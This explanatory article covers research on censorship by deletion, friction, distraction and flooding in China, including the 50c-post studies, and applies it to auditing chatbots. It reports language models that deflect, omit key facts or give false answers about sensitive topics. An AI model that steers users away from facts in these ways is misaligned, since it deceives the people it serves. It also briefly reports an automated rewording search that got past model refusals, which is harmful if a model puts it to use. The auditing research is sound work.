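# Auditing AI answers that redirect instead of refusing: what research on censorship by distraction and flooding shows

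## What are deletion, friction, distraction and flooding, and what would they look like in a chatbot?

Censorship is the restriction of what people can say, read or find out. Since the early 2010s, political scientists who study the Chinese internet have described methods beyond bans and prison sentences. A government can remove posts, slow down websites that carry unwelcome news, or publish so much other material that few readers find that news. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, can keep information from users in comparable ways. A model may openly decline to answer, or it may reply fluently about something else, which is much harder to count. Scholars of government censorship had earlier faced a similar problem, because they had to find things that a government wanted nobody to notice. Most of the evidence about both governments and models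 comes from China and may not hold elsewhere.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, sorted methods of censorship by how they affect people who might read or spread information. She set out the scheme in her 2014 doctoral dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, and developed it in her 2018 book, *Censored*.

Fear works through the threat of punishment. In one case from the dissertation, police detained a middle-school pupil who had claimed that officers in Gansu province were complicit in a death at a karaoke bar. Such cases are rare among ordinary users. Roberts (2017) explained in her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the Chinese government aims its threats mostly at journalists, activists, entertainers and others with a large following.

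Friction makes information harder or slower to reach but does not block it. Roberts compares it to a tax that takes people's time, money or patience. Her everyday example is a slow website. After Google stopped filtering its search results in China in 2010, the government retaliated by throttling the company's services, and Gmail loaded for only about a quarter of requests. Anyone willing to wait could still use it. Roberts interviewed young people that summer, and most of the former Gmail users among them had moved to Chinese providers. Many of them did not know that the government had caused the delays. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Slowness may not explain all of that fall, because the government had also blocked Google's Hong Kong search page and, by some accounts, Google was already losing to its Chinese rival Baidu.

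Flooding adds large amounts of other content, so that readers overlook the unwanted content or see it only in diluted form. Unlike friction, which makes a piece of information harder to get, flooding makes competing information easier to get. Roberts found an example in Chinese propaganda documents, which describe how a local government defended a controversial chemical plant. Officials contacted as many newspapers as they could, gave them scientific studies that predicted little environmental damage, and hired experts to post in online forums. A resident who looked up the plant would have found the government's case first, and in several places. Roberts adds in her testimony that flooding also burdens readers directly, because telling good information from bad takes effort.

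Deletion and distraction, both common terms in this research, overlap with these mechanisms. Deletion means removing published content. Roberts classifies it as friction because readers can usually still find the information elsewhere with more searching. But someone who sees their own post vanish may take it as a warning, in which case the deletion works through fear.

Distraction means changing the subject rather than arguing or deleting. Flooding can be used to distract, but it can also be used to argue, as officials did in the campaign for the chemical plant. The Chinese government also directs people to write social media comments as if they were ordinary citizens, which researchers call 50c posts. Roberts and two co-authors estimated that there are about 448 million of these posts a year, and found that they mostly cheer for the government and avoid arguing. Leaked emails from a local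 propaganda office, which Roberts analyses in *Censored*, suggest that the aim was more to prevent debates than to win them. Some of the posts were irrelevant.

### Why a government might prefer the quieter methods

Fear works only if people know what is forbidden, but that knowledge also creates problems for the censor. A visible ban makes people angry and shows that the government has something to hide. It can also draw people towards what is banned, which Roberts calls the Streisand effect in an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*. And people who are afraid to complain stop telling the central government about corrupt local officials, which is information rulers have reasons to want.

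Friction and flooding avoid much of this because the people they affect may never notice. In a 2020 interview with Chen, *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts speaks of "plausible deniability" because a user with a slow connection cannot tell whether a technical fault or the government is the cause. Tech Policy Press's *How Cyberattacks Became a Censorship Tool* describes a similar problem outside China, in Venezuela, where attackers overwhelm news sites with traffic until they stop responding. Readers see a page that will not load, and even specialists struggle to work out who is responsible. Flooding is even harder to notice because it need not touch the unwanted information.

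The quiet methods depend on people not caring very much, so friction stops the mildly curious but not the determined. When the Chinese government blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, mainland users who missed it looked for a way around the block. Roberts and her co-author William Hobbs believe that they downloaded millions of virtual private networks, the tools that get past the national firewall, and many then read other blocked sites.

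### How a language model comes to withhold

Information can drop out of a chatbot's answer at several stages. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) name four places where developers restrict what a model produces: the training data, the training itself, the instructions that accompany a conversation, and the filters around the model.

Censorship can affect a chatbot first through its training data, because a model can hardly report what those data leave out. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) points out that decades of deletion have left Chinese-language text with little about protests, so a model may lack the facts without anyone having told it to hide them. Text that a state adds can also affect a model's answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and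 colleagues (2026) gave an openly available model extra training on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable.

Developers then have people or other models rate alternative replies to the same question, and train the model further to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. If the raters reward a polite change of subject on some topic, the model will learn to change the subject when that topic comes up.

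The developer, or an operator (a business that builds its own product on the model), can also put instructions, which users normally don't see, before every conversation. In one harmless, public example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instructs Claude to tell users who ask about prices or message limits that it doesn't know, and to point them to a web page. An operator could write the same kind of instruction about a politician or a protest.

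Filters are separate programs that check the question or the answer and can replace the answer with an error message or a fixed notice. They can make the same model behave differently depending on how a person reaches it. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put the same 100 statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through the public website and through the programming interface that developers use. A language model acting as judge marked 18% of each system's website answers as moderated, compared with 13% of ChatGPT's answers and 9% of Gemini's through the programming interface. The human and automated judges often disagreed about moderation, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

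The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers layer safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. The usual aim is to prevent misuse. These safeguards are not inherently political, but Chinese law gives them a political purpose. Rules that took effect in August 2023 forbid, among other things, content that harms the nation's image or undermines "national unity and social stability", and providers whose services could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment before release.

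Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a filter applies only to the provider's own service, whereas a restriction trained into the weights, the numbers that make up the model, is present in every copy of the model. A user who sees only the answer usually cannot tell whether a filter or training produced it.

### One question, four answers

Suppose that residents of Port Verrin, an imaginary harbour city, marched for three days in May against a planned waste incinerator. Police detained 41 people, one of whom died in custody, and in June the council dropped the plan. A user asks a chatbot what happened at the Port Verrin protests. The four possible answers below illustrate deletion, friction, distraction and flooding.

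| Kind of answer | What the chatbot writes |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Deflection | "Port Verrin is a harbour city with a long shipbuilding tradition and a popular summer regatta. Residents who have questions about local planning can contact the municipal information office, which publishes regular updates." |
| Omission | "Residents marched for three days in May against a planned waste incinerator. The council dropped the plan in June." |
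| Full answer | "Residents marched for three days in May against a planned waste incinerator. Police detained 41 people, one of whom died in custody. The council dropped the plan in June." |

In a refusal, the model openly declines to help. Error messages and fixed notices also count as refusals. In a deflection, the model neither declines nor gives what the user asked for. An omission addresses the question but leaves out facts central to it. Every sentence in the second and third answers may be true. A careful reader who knows nothing about Port Verrin could still spot the deflection by comparing it with the question, but only someone who knew about the arrests could spot the omission.

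Real answers do not always fit neatly into the four types. Liu and colleagues asked Kimi, a Chinese-developed model, for help with organising a lawful petition. For a Canadian city, it gave a practical framework. When they changed only the place names to Chinese ones, it deflected by citing citizens' right to express opinions in accordance with the law and pointing to official channels. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, the model omitted the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". They also found outright falsehood, which fits none of the four types. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

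The definitions describe a model's answers, regardless of their cause. A model may deflect because someone trained it to, or because it only has information about Port Verrin's regatta.

Other studies define these categories differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Noels and colleagues count refusals and entirely off-topic replies as "hard" censorship and omissions as "soft" censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models treat Taiwan's sovereignty, uses the same two terms but counts evasive and deflecting replies as soft. The regatta answer would therefore be hard censorship in the first study and soft in the second.

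The methods of human censors have rough counterparts in chatbots. A refusal is like a page that announces a block, since the user at least knows to look elsewhere. A deflection acts as a distraction. An omission affects the reader much as deletion does, because nothing shows that a sentence is missing. Any of the three can also involve friction, whenever the user could get the full answer by rewording the question. Liu and colleagues ran an automated search for such rewordings and obtained the requested help in 74.5% of the cases that Chinese-developed models had at first refused in English. Flooding needs volume, so it is more likely to appear in long, padded answers and in the text that models learn from than in a single short answer.

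An audit is a systematic test from outside, in which someone puts many questions to a model and classifies the answers. With thousands of answers to sort, the easiest way to find refusals is to search for phrases that models use to decline. Pan and Xu, who put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, used keywords together with a 100-character limit on answer length. But refusals come in unexpected wording. One read, in translation, "I'm very sorry, as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information", which a search for "can't help" would miss. Pan and Xu therefore had people read the outputs first to collect the phrases, and they measured the length and accuracy of the answers separately.

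An audit that relied only on the keywords would flag the first Port Verrin answer and pass the other three. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, give the example of a model that describes the photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as "a military parade". A keyword search would miss this answer because it contains no refusal phrase. If a developer retrained a model to talk about the regatta instead of apologising, the model's score on such an audit would improve, but users would learn no more about the protest and would lose the one sign that something was missing.

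## How did researchers detect deletion and then distraction on Chinese social media?

Deleted posts are hard to study because they are usually gone before researchers can look for them. In 2011, three political scientists at Harvard University, including Margaret Roberts, avoided this problem by copying posts before the censors had read them. Posts that the government had added were much harder to find, and the same researchers found them only because someone leaked a local propaganda office's emails.

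### Copying posts before the censors read them

The companies that run websites in China do much of the deleting. The government can fine a company or shut its site for ignoring the rules, so companies employ their own censors, as many as 1,000 at a single site. These censors read posts largely by hand after publication. The method King, Pan and Roberts (2013) used in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* relied on computers copying posts before censors read them.

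The researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese blogging sites and forums during the first half of 2011, then checked each post repeatedly to see whether it was still there. The sites replaced deleted posts with notices, which sometimes showed Jingjing and Chacha, the cartoon mascots of the internet police, so the researchers could easily tell a deletion from a server failure.

The researchers chose 85 topics to search for, because a random sample of everything on the Chinese internet would have contained too little about any one subject. They graded the topics in advance by political sensitivity, with the dissident artist Ai Weiwei in the high group, the one-child policy in the middle and a popular video game in the low group. Keyword searches on these topics yielded 3,674,698 posts over six months, and the team drew 127,283 of them at random for closer analysis. Further rounds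 of collection brought the total to more than 11 million posts.

The team watched posts about three news stories almost continuously for nine days to measure how quickly censors deleted them. One story was a crash on the Shanghai subway. The others concerned Bo Xilai, a politician who had just fallen from power, and his wife Gu Kailai, who was convicted of murder. The vast majority of deletions came within 24 hours of posting, although a few came more than five days later.

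Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. A topic's sensitivity was a poor predictor of whether they would remove a post. They removed 16% of posts on low-sensitivity topics, 17% on medium-sensitivity topics and 24% on high-sensitivity topics.

Timing was more informative, because online talk about a subject tends to stay fairly level and then jump when something happens. The researchers counted the daily posts on each topic and looked for bursts, when the count rose far above its normal level. Their statistical procedure gave nearly the same results as a simple cut-off of three standard deviations (a measure of how much the daily count usually varies). They found 87 bursts in 67 of the 85 topics. They read the posts in each burst, identified the event behind it, and sorted the events into five types: government policy, other news, pornography, criticism of the censors, and events with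 collective-action potential.

A message has collective-action potential if it could help people organise, rather than just criticise. King and colleagues judged this by the event a message was about, because people would rarely agree on the potential of a single post. An event qualified if it involved an offline protest or crowd, concerned someone who had organised such action before, or stirred the kind of nationalist feeling that had led to protests in the past. Two coders working separately agreed on 86 of the 87 events.

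For each burst, the researchers took the percentage of posts that censors deleted during the burst and subtracted the percentage they deleted on the same topic at other times. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective-action potential, minus 1 for policy and minus 4 for other news, so a surge of posts about a new policy brought no extra deletion on average. Censors deleted pornography and criticism of the censors heavily all the time.

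Posts about protests might have been more hostile to the government than posts about policy, so the team compared critical and supportive posts about the same events. Censors removed roughly 80% of both kinds when the subject was Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia or a series of bombings in the city of Fuzhou. They removed roughly 10% of both kinds when the subject was the one-child policy, corruption policy or food prices. Censors deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's record on compensating people for demolished homes, but left up one that called the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi province, greedy, unjust and inhumane. One of the most heavily censored events was a non-political rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, set off by a false rumour after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan that iodised salt protects against radiation.

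Other political scientists, including Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, have since re-examined the claim that censors tolerate criticism. In *The Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao ran a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals and found that censors were inclined to tolerate complaints about poor public services but to block challenges to the Communist Party's leading role. The sample was small, and a survey only shows what people say they would do, but the result is a reason not to take the 2013 finding to mean that censors tolerate every kind of criticism.

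### Submitting posts and running a forum

Revisiting can only catch the deletion of posts that appeared in the first place. Many Chinese sites use an automatic filter to hold back new posts until a censor has reviewed them, and posts that are never released don't enter the researchers' sample. The method also can't rule out that posts about protests differ from posts about policy in some unmeasured way that prompts the deletions.

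An experiment could address both problems. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, published in *Science*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts between April and July 2013. Native Chinese speakers wrote the posts, each unique and modeled on real ones. The posts about protests and the posts about policy contained the same keywords, came from the same writers and were 100 to 200 characters long.

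In each round, every account submitted one post about an event with collective-action potential and one about an ordinary policy or news story. The researchers randomly assigned each account to support the government in the first post and criticise it in the second, or the reverse. The four events included a protest by villagers in Panxu after officials took their land for a golf course, and a deadly clash between police and members of the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang.

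Writing about one of these events instead of an ordinary story raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post supported or opposed the government made almost no difference. The team also tested cases just outside their definition, a protest held only online and a march in Hong Kong, and found no clear effect for either. When President Xi Jinping's visit to a Beijing bun shop set off a burst of comment, they returned to the older method of revisiting posts. They estimated that censors had removed 18% of the posts that criticised Xi and 14% of those that supported him, with overlapping margins of error.

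The experiment also showed how much speech the earlier study could not have seen. Of the 100 sites, 66 held back at least some posts for review. The filters caught 40% of the team's posts, and 63% of those never appeared. The filters were bad at identifying posts about collective action, and if anything they held back slightly more posts in favour of the government than against it. On one new anti-corruption policy, the supportive posts used the word "corruption" more often than the critical ones, so they were more likely to trip a keyword filter. Human censors had to read the posts to correct the filters' mistakes.

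King and colleagues set up a Chinese discussion forum, visible only to their team, to learn how filtering worked from the inside. They bought a web address, rented server space and installed software that many Chinese forums use. Interviews with censors are risky for everyone involved and give only part of the picture, but the software company's support staff, whose job was to answer customers' questions, readily explained how to meet what they took to be the government's requirements. The staff advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this the researchers estimated that Chinese companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, not counting those in government.

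The software arrived with no filtering switched on. Site owners could screen posts by keyword, by the user's record or internet address, or by the time of day, and their different choices explained why earlier researchers had produced conflicting lists of forbidden words. The team also used the forum to check their own list against an independent source. They had inferred their list by comparing posts that the filters held with posts that went straight through. A software supplier offered its customers a keyword list dated April 2013, and it contained every word the team had inferred for events up to that date.

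### Why distraction escaped these methods

All this work depended on posts going missing. Revisiting a 50c post does not expose it, because the government wants people to see it and leaves it up. Submitting test posts does not help either, because the censors' response to a test post does not show who wrote the other posts on the page. Burst detection can show that talk about a subject has suddenly increased, but not whether the posts come from enthusiastic citizens or from officials following instructions.

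Researchers therefore had to guess what government commentators would look like in order to find them. Yang, Yang and Wilson (2015), in *Penny for Your Thoughts*, tried this on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They collected posts that 2,066 politically active celebrities made between August 2012 and August 2013, along with the comments on those posts, for a total of 26 million messages from 2.7 million users. They reasoned that people working under central orders would write similar things, so they dropped users with fewer than ten messages and grouped the rest by how similar their wording was. They then removed the groups that mostly posted links, as spammers do, and kept those whose vocabulary was unusually political.

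That left 290 users in 12 groups. The researchers read everything the users had written and found 75 who favoured the government, but no sign that they were working together. They concluded that either the commentators had not been active on Weibo during that year or estimates of their numbers were vastly inflated. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth, meaning no posts already known to be the government's work, against which to test the filters. The method would miss real commentators who behaved differently from what the researchers had imagined.

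### What the leaked emails contained

Some ground truth was already public. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province. The emails included copies of social media comments that government employees had sent to the office to claim credit for completing their assignments. Journalists had quoted a few examples, and Yang and colleagues mentioned the leak in their paper. But the archive was a disorganised mix of screenshots, spreadsheets, slides and attachments, and nobody had analysed it systematically.

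King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, used hand coding and software to extract 43,757 50c posts from 2,341 of the emails. They could not find out how the leak had happened, but they checked the people, phone numbers, accounts and posts mentioned in the emails against outside sources, and everything matched.

The archive showed that more than 200 government bodies in Zhanggong, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, had produced 99.3% of the posts. This contradicted the rumour behind the name "50c", that the government pays ordinary people 50 Chinese cents, about eight US cents, for each post. The researchers found no evidence of payment by the post, and guessed that commenting was part of the job.

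They then sorted the posts by content, using five categories:

- taunting of foreign countries, which includes mockery of people in China who hold pro-Western or pro-democracy views;
- argumentative praise or criticism, in which the writer takes a side on a disputed issue;
- non-argumentative praise or suggestions, such as thanks for a programme to replace mud-brick houses;
- factual reporting, such as a notice that motorways will be free over a holiday;
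- cheerleading, which covers patriotic slogans, inspirational quotations and tributes to revolutionary martyrs.

Most people who had written about 50c members expected the first two categories to dominate. To measure that expectation, King and colleagues collected 9,911 social media posts from 2010 to 2015 that contained the words "50c party", and from these they traced 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of being members. Of these 128 posts, 29% taunted foreign countries and 36% argued, so 65% fell into the two expected categories, while only 5% were cheerleading.

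None of the 200 posts randomly sampled from the leaked emails taunted or argued. If even 5% of the posts in the archive had done so, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been about 1 in 28,000. The researchers searched the rest of the archive and eventually found a few such posts. They also estimated, without classifying every post, that about 80% of the posts in the archive were cheerleading and 14% were non-argumentative praise or suggestions.

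The posts came in bursts. More than 18,000, around two-fifths of the archive, appeared around the Qingming festival in April 2013, when Chinese families tend their ancestors' graves. These posts praised those who had died for China. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the district office sent an email at 5:30 pm pointing out popular posts about the violence. By 8 pm it was reporting to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and the "China Dream", President Xi's slogan for national revival. Another 3,500 posts appeared around the time of an explosion at the railway station in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital.

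These findings may explain why the search on Weibo found nothing. The period that Yang and colleagues studied included the Qingming burst, but their filter for political vocabulary picked out words such as "democracy", "lawyer" and "Japan", so tributes to martyrs would probably have scored low. They also searched the comments under celebrities' posts, whereas more than half of the comments with a recorded location in the Zhanggong archive were on government websites.

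### From one district to the rest of China

Zhanggong might have been unusual, because it was part of an area that the Communists governed in the early 1930s, and a district with that history might especially revere martyrs. Employees might also have reported their cheerful posts to the office and left out their arguments. King and colleagues checked for selective reporting by downloading everything that 498 of the leaked Weibo accounts had posted.

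To identify 50c accounts that no leak had exposed, the researchers needed criteria that did not depend on what the accounts wrote. If they had searched for cheerful messages, they would inevitably have found that 50c posts were cheerful. They classed an account as suspected 50c if it had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded a post by the county government's Weibo account. Among the leaked accounts, those that met both criteria posted much the same mixture of content as those that did not.

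The team used the rules to find 829 more accounts in Zhanggong. It then applied the rules to 100 counties chosen at random from 1,338 whose propaganda departments were organised like Zhanggong's.

| Category | Posts by people accused of being 50c | Posts in the leaked emails | All posts by leaked Weibo accounts | Newly found accounts in Zhanggong | Suspected accounts in other counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
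| Taunting of foreign countries | 29% | almost none | almost none | 4% | 4% |
| Argumentative praise or criticism | 36% | almost none | 6% | almost none | 4% |
| Non-argumentative praise or suggestions | 22% | 14% | 23% | 22% | 9% |
| Factual reporting | 8% | very few | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| Cheerleading | 5% | about 80% | 51% | 57% | 64% |

Cheerleading made up a smaller share outside the emails, so the 80% figure describes what employees reported to one office, not the whole country. But arguing and taunting were uncommon in every group. Their combined share was highest, at 11%, among the leaked accounts that did not meet the two rules.

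The two rules could still have picked out enthusiasts with no connection to the government, so the researchers posed as ordinary users and privately messaged a question to a random sample of the suspected accounts. Finger Lakes Public Radio (2016) quoted an English version, which praised the person's comment as "really inspiring" and asked whether they had any experience of "public opinion guidance management" or online commenting. The researchers used the government's own polite terms because "50c" is an insult.

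Covert commentators have good reason to lie about this, so King and colleagues put the same question to two other groups. These were known 50c members from the leaked archive and a random sample of Weibo users who had more than ten followers, did not interact with government accounts, and so were presumably not members. Among those who replied, 59% of the suspected accounts said yes, as did 57% of the known members and 19% of the presumed non-members.

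The 57% is the most useful of these figures because it shows how often real members admit to the work when asked this way. The suspected accounts answered almost exactly as known members did, so the researchers inferred that essentially all of the suspects who replied were real members. Their evidence is strong but hard for others to check. Only 6.5% of the people they approached replied, and the researchers kept the number of respondents secret to protect them, so outsiders cannot tell how far apart the two groups might really be. The 19% also suggests that some ordinary users took "online commenting" literally.

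The timing of new accounts also suggests that senior leaders directed the commentators. In February 2014, President Xi told a meeting of senior officials to improve their guidance of online opinion. Commentators in Zhanggong normally created about eight accounts a month, but that month they created 156. In the wider set of suspected accounts, new accounts averaged 19 a month but reached 174 two months after the meeting.

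### How the estimate of 448 million was made

The estimate that officials write 448 million posts a year comes from scaling up the leaked Zhanggong archive, which contained 30,215 posts from its first 365 days. The researchers had found 1,031 accounts in the district that met their two rules, but only 202 of these appeared in the archive, so they assumed that it had missed the same proportion of posts as accounts. They then assumed that officials elsewhere wrote about as many posts per local internet user as those in Zhanggong.

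| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a year in Zhanggong | 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ (468,461 residents × 62% online) | 0.531 |
| Posts a year in Jiangxi province | 0.531 × about 20 million internet users | 10.65 million |
| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million internet users | 0.7255 |
| Posts a year in China | 0.7255 × 617.58 million internet users | 448 million |

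The result is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. King and colleagues could not calculate a margin of error, but set out their assumptions so that others could change them. The first step relies heavily on accounts that met the two rules, yet such accounts had produced only 689 of the 43,757 leaked posts. The calculation also puts the number of internet users in Jiangxi at about 20 million in one step and 14.68 million in the next. Using 20 million in both steps would give a national total of about 328 million. An early draft of the study gave a total higher than the published one, and Finger Lakes Public Radio reported 488 million in its headline.

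Slightly more than half of the estimated 448 million posts were on government websites. The other 212 million were scattered among about 80 billion posts a year on commercial sites. The paper gives the proportion on commercial sites as 1 in 178, but that figure comes from dividing 80 billion by all 448 million posts. Dividing by 212 million gives about 1 in 380.

Such averages hide large differences between websites. Miller (2016), in *Automated Detection of Chinese Government Astroturfers Using Network and Social Metadata*, analysed data on 70 million comments from 19 Chinese news websites and attributed about 15% of them to government commentators. Readers of those sites would have seen official comments far more often than Weibo users would.

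### What the posts were for

Researchers know from the leaked emails what the commentators wrote, but they had to infer why the government wanted it written. King and colleagues concluded that the aim was to distract people from arguments and from events that might bring crowds onto the streets. In Harvard Magazine, King compared the tactic to ending a family quarrel by suggesting that everyone go out for ice cream. The bursts after the Shanshan riots and around the Urumqi explosion fit this explanation, as does an instruction in the emails to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events".

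Most of the other large bursts coincided with holidays or political meetings. The researchers point out that officials expect unrest at such times, and that Qingming in particular has a history of protest. But Qingming is also a day for honouring the dead, so a propaganda office would probably praise martyrs then even if it weren't trying to distract anyone. The researchers acknowledge that they could not determine the cause of every burst because there are so many possible triggers.

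King and colleagues considered five other explanations for their evidence. The hardest to dismiss is that 50c posts are routine propaganda, which unmotivated officials produce because that is what propaganda offices do. The researchers call this "definitely possible", but reply that propaganda departments have traditionally tried to shape opinion about particular issues, which these posts don't do, and that routine work would not explain the coordinated bursts of posts around sensitive moments.

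Cheerful posts might also improve readers' opinion of the government by putting them in a good mood. The researchers thought this might well happen but doubted that the effect was large, and suggested testing it in a laboratory. Another possible purpose is to dilute negative opinion. The posts can't do this on a particular issue, because they are about something else. Posts saluting martyrs, for example, don't change the balance between critics and supporters of a new tax. They do reduce the share of negative comments among all posts, but it is unclear whether that influences readers.

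A fourth reading is that the posts warn people that the state is watching. This seems unlikely, since a warning works only if people recognise it, and users do not know which posts come from the government. Finally, some posts the coders classed as praise or factual reporting might have been sarcastic arguments. This would matter only if the sarcasm fooled the Chinese-speaking coders but was clear to ordinary readers. Even if the coders had misread every post in those categories, cheerleading would still have been the largest group.

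After journalists obtained the early draft in 2016, *Global Times*, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, published a Chinese-only editorial about it. The editorial summarised the findings without disputing them and defended "public opinion guidance" as necessary to stop contentious issues from spreading out of control online. The researchers took this as tacit confirmation of both the archive and their account of the government's motives. The editorial is suggestive, but the newspaper does not speak officially for the government, and not disputing a finding is weaker than confirming it.

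Nobody knows how well the distraction worked. King and colleagues argue that large bursts of irrelevant posts must draw away some attention, because people have only so much of it, but they say they could not measure the effect. Their data record what officials posted and when, but not what readers looked at or would have discussed without those posts.

### Why experienced observers were wrong

Before King and colleagues analysed the archive, nearly everyone who wrote about 50c members, including journalists and most academics, believed that they picked arguments with the government's critics. King and colleagues say they had believed this too, as did the users who accused one another of being 50c members. The accused included Lin Yifu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, as well as a comedian and a marketing executive, none of whom seems likely to have been a government commentator.

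The mistake is understandable, because people may wonder who is paying a stranger who argues with them, but they have little reason to suspect someone who posts a tribute to fallen soldiers on a public holiday. Each accusation then became another example of what a 50c post supposedly looked like. More data could not correct the mistake while researchers used the same belief to choose which posts to examine, and 26 million Weibo messages had not corrected it. Two hundred posts were enough to correct it once researchers knew that government employees had written them. Anyone who wants to detect deflection in a language model similarly needs some answers whose origin is known, because the most noticeable evasions may not be the most common.

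## Do people notice when they are being steered away from a subject?

If users reliably noticed deflection, an auditor could find it by reading their complaints. Studies of Chinese social media only partly show whether people notice, because King and colleagues could not measure whether 50c posts drew readers' attention away. More direct evidence comes from studies of people who encountered other kinds of censorship, audiences who heard a speaker dodge a question, and users who rated different styles of chatbot refusal.

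### People who could see that something was missing

In the summer of 2013, Roberts gave 150 students at two Beijing universities a page of links to blog posts and five minutes to read whatever interested them. The posts covered protests against a chemical plant, protests in Hong Kong, a scandal about an official's son, and fears of an economic crisis. For a randomly chosen group, the first post they opened on one of these subjects led to the blog host's error page for missing posts. Although the students had some reason to be careful, because they knew Roberts was recording what they did, those who met the error page were more likely than the others to open another post on the same subject next. They also opened more posts on it overall, and were more likely to say that the government should censor less.

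Only two-thirds of the students took the error page for censorship. Roberts found the strongest effects in this group, and no significant effect among students who blamed a technical fault or thought the blogger had removed the post. The second group was small, so she could have missed a modest effect. But the pattern suggests that students reacted because they believed someone was hiding something, and that a missing post alone had little effect.

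Users of a real site, Weibo, reacted in much the same way. For *Censored*, Roberts searched an archive of Weibo posts for pairs in which similar users had written matching posts and censors had removed only one. The user whose post survived shows roughly what the other would have done without the deletion. Users who lost a post were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020) no longer required exact matches. They paired posts that covered similar topics and were about equally likely to attract a censor. They found that a deletion made later deletions more likely but did not change how much people wrote. Either the censors began watching those users more closely or the users turned to more sensitive subjects.

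An earlier test in Roberts's dissertation compared up to five posts from before a deletion with up to five from after it for each of 516 bloggers. The bloggers wrote very slightly less about politics afterwards and were no less critical of the government. But Roberts had to leave out blogs that had disappeared, and some of their owners may have quit out of fear.

These results do not show that Chinese users are unafraid. In a survey reported in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4% of people who had used Weibo said they censored themselves, and 48% of participants gave avoiding a police summons as a reason. The two kinds of evidence are compatible because people may avoid certain subjects out of habit, which a comparison of behaviour before and after one deletion would not detect.

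### Losing Instagram, and gaining the open internet

China's block on Instagram in 2014 shows how people respond when they lose something they use every day. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) compared activity after the block with the trend before it. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, reports in a summary of the study that one virtual private network (VPN) app rose in a single day from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. By 30 September four of the 50 most popular free apps were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*, and members of one Instagram forum were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials every minute.

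A VPN that restores access to Instagram also opens every other blocked site. By 1 November, Chinese-language Twitter accounts had gained 33,750 more followers than expected from the earlier trend. The newcomers wanted their photographs back and had not set out to defy the government or read about politics. About 80% of the accounts they followed first were about entertainment or sport, but within two days, according to Lantern's summary, they were discussing the Hong Kong protests at the same rate as established users. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect.

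This block was about as noticeable as censorship can be, because everyone who opened the app knew immediately what they had lost access to. It still worked on most people, since Instagram use from mainland China fell overall.

### People who did not know what they were missing

Most censorship is less obvious. In a 2015 survey of urban residents that Roberts analysed for *Censored*, only 52% of internet users knew that the Great Firewall existed and could be bypassed. Only 5% of all respondents had ever bypassed it. Few of those who knew about the Firewall but had not bypassed it mentioned fear. They had no reason to bypass it, did not know how, or thought it too much trouble. Roberts says in her testimony that few people report losing a post of their own, and that most readers will not notice when someone else's post disappears.

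Censorship can affect people who don't notice it. Fewer censors work at weekends, so sensitive posts stay up longer. Roberts used this difference to study online discussion of 120 self-immolations in protests over Tibet between 2011 and 2013, and found that people discussed the weekend cases for longer than the weekday ones. Weekday readers saw fewer posts and dropped the subject sooner without being told to.

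The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and found that access alone changed little. Some students also received temporary incentives to read blocked news. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, reports that these students kept reading blocked sites after the incentives ended. Students newly exposed to uncensored news were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 13.7% more likely to know about foreign protests such as the Arab Spring. They were also more pessimistic about China's economy and government, and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad.

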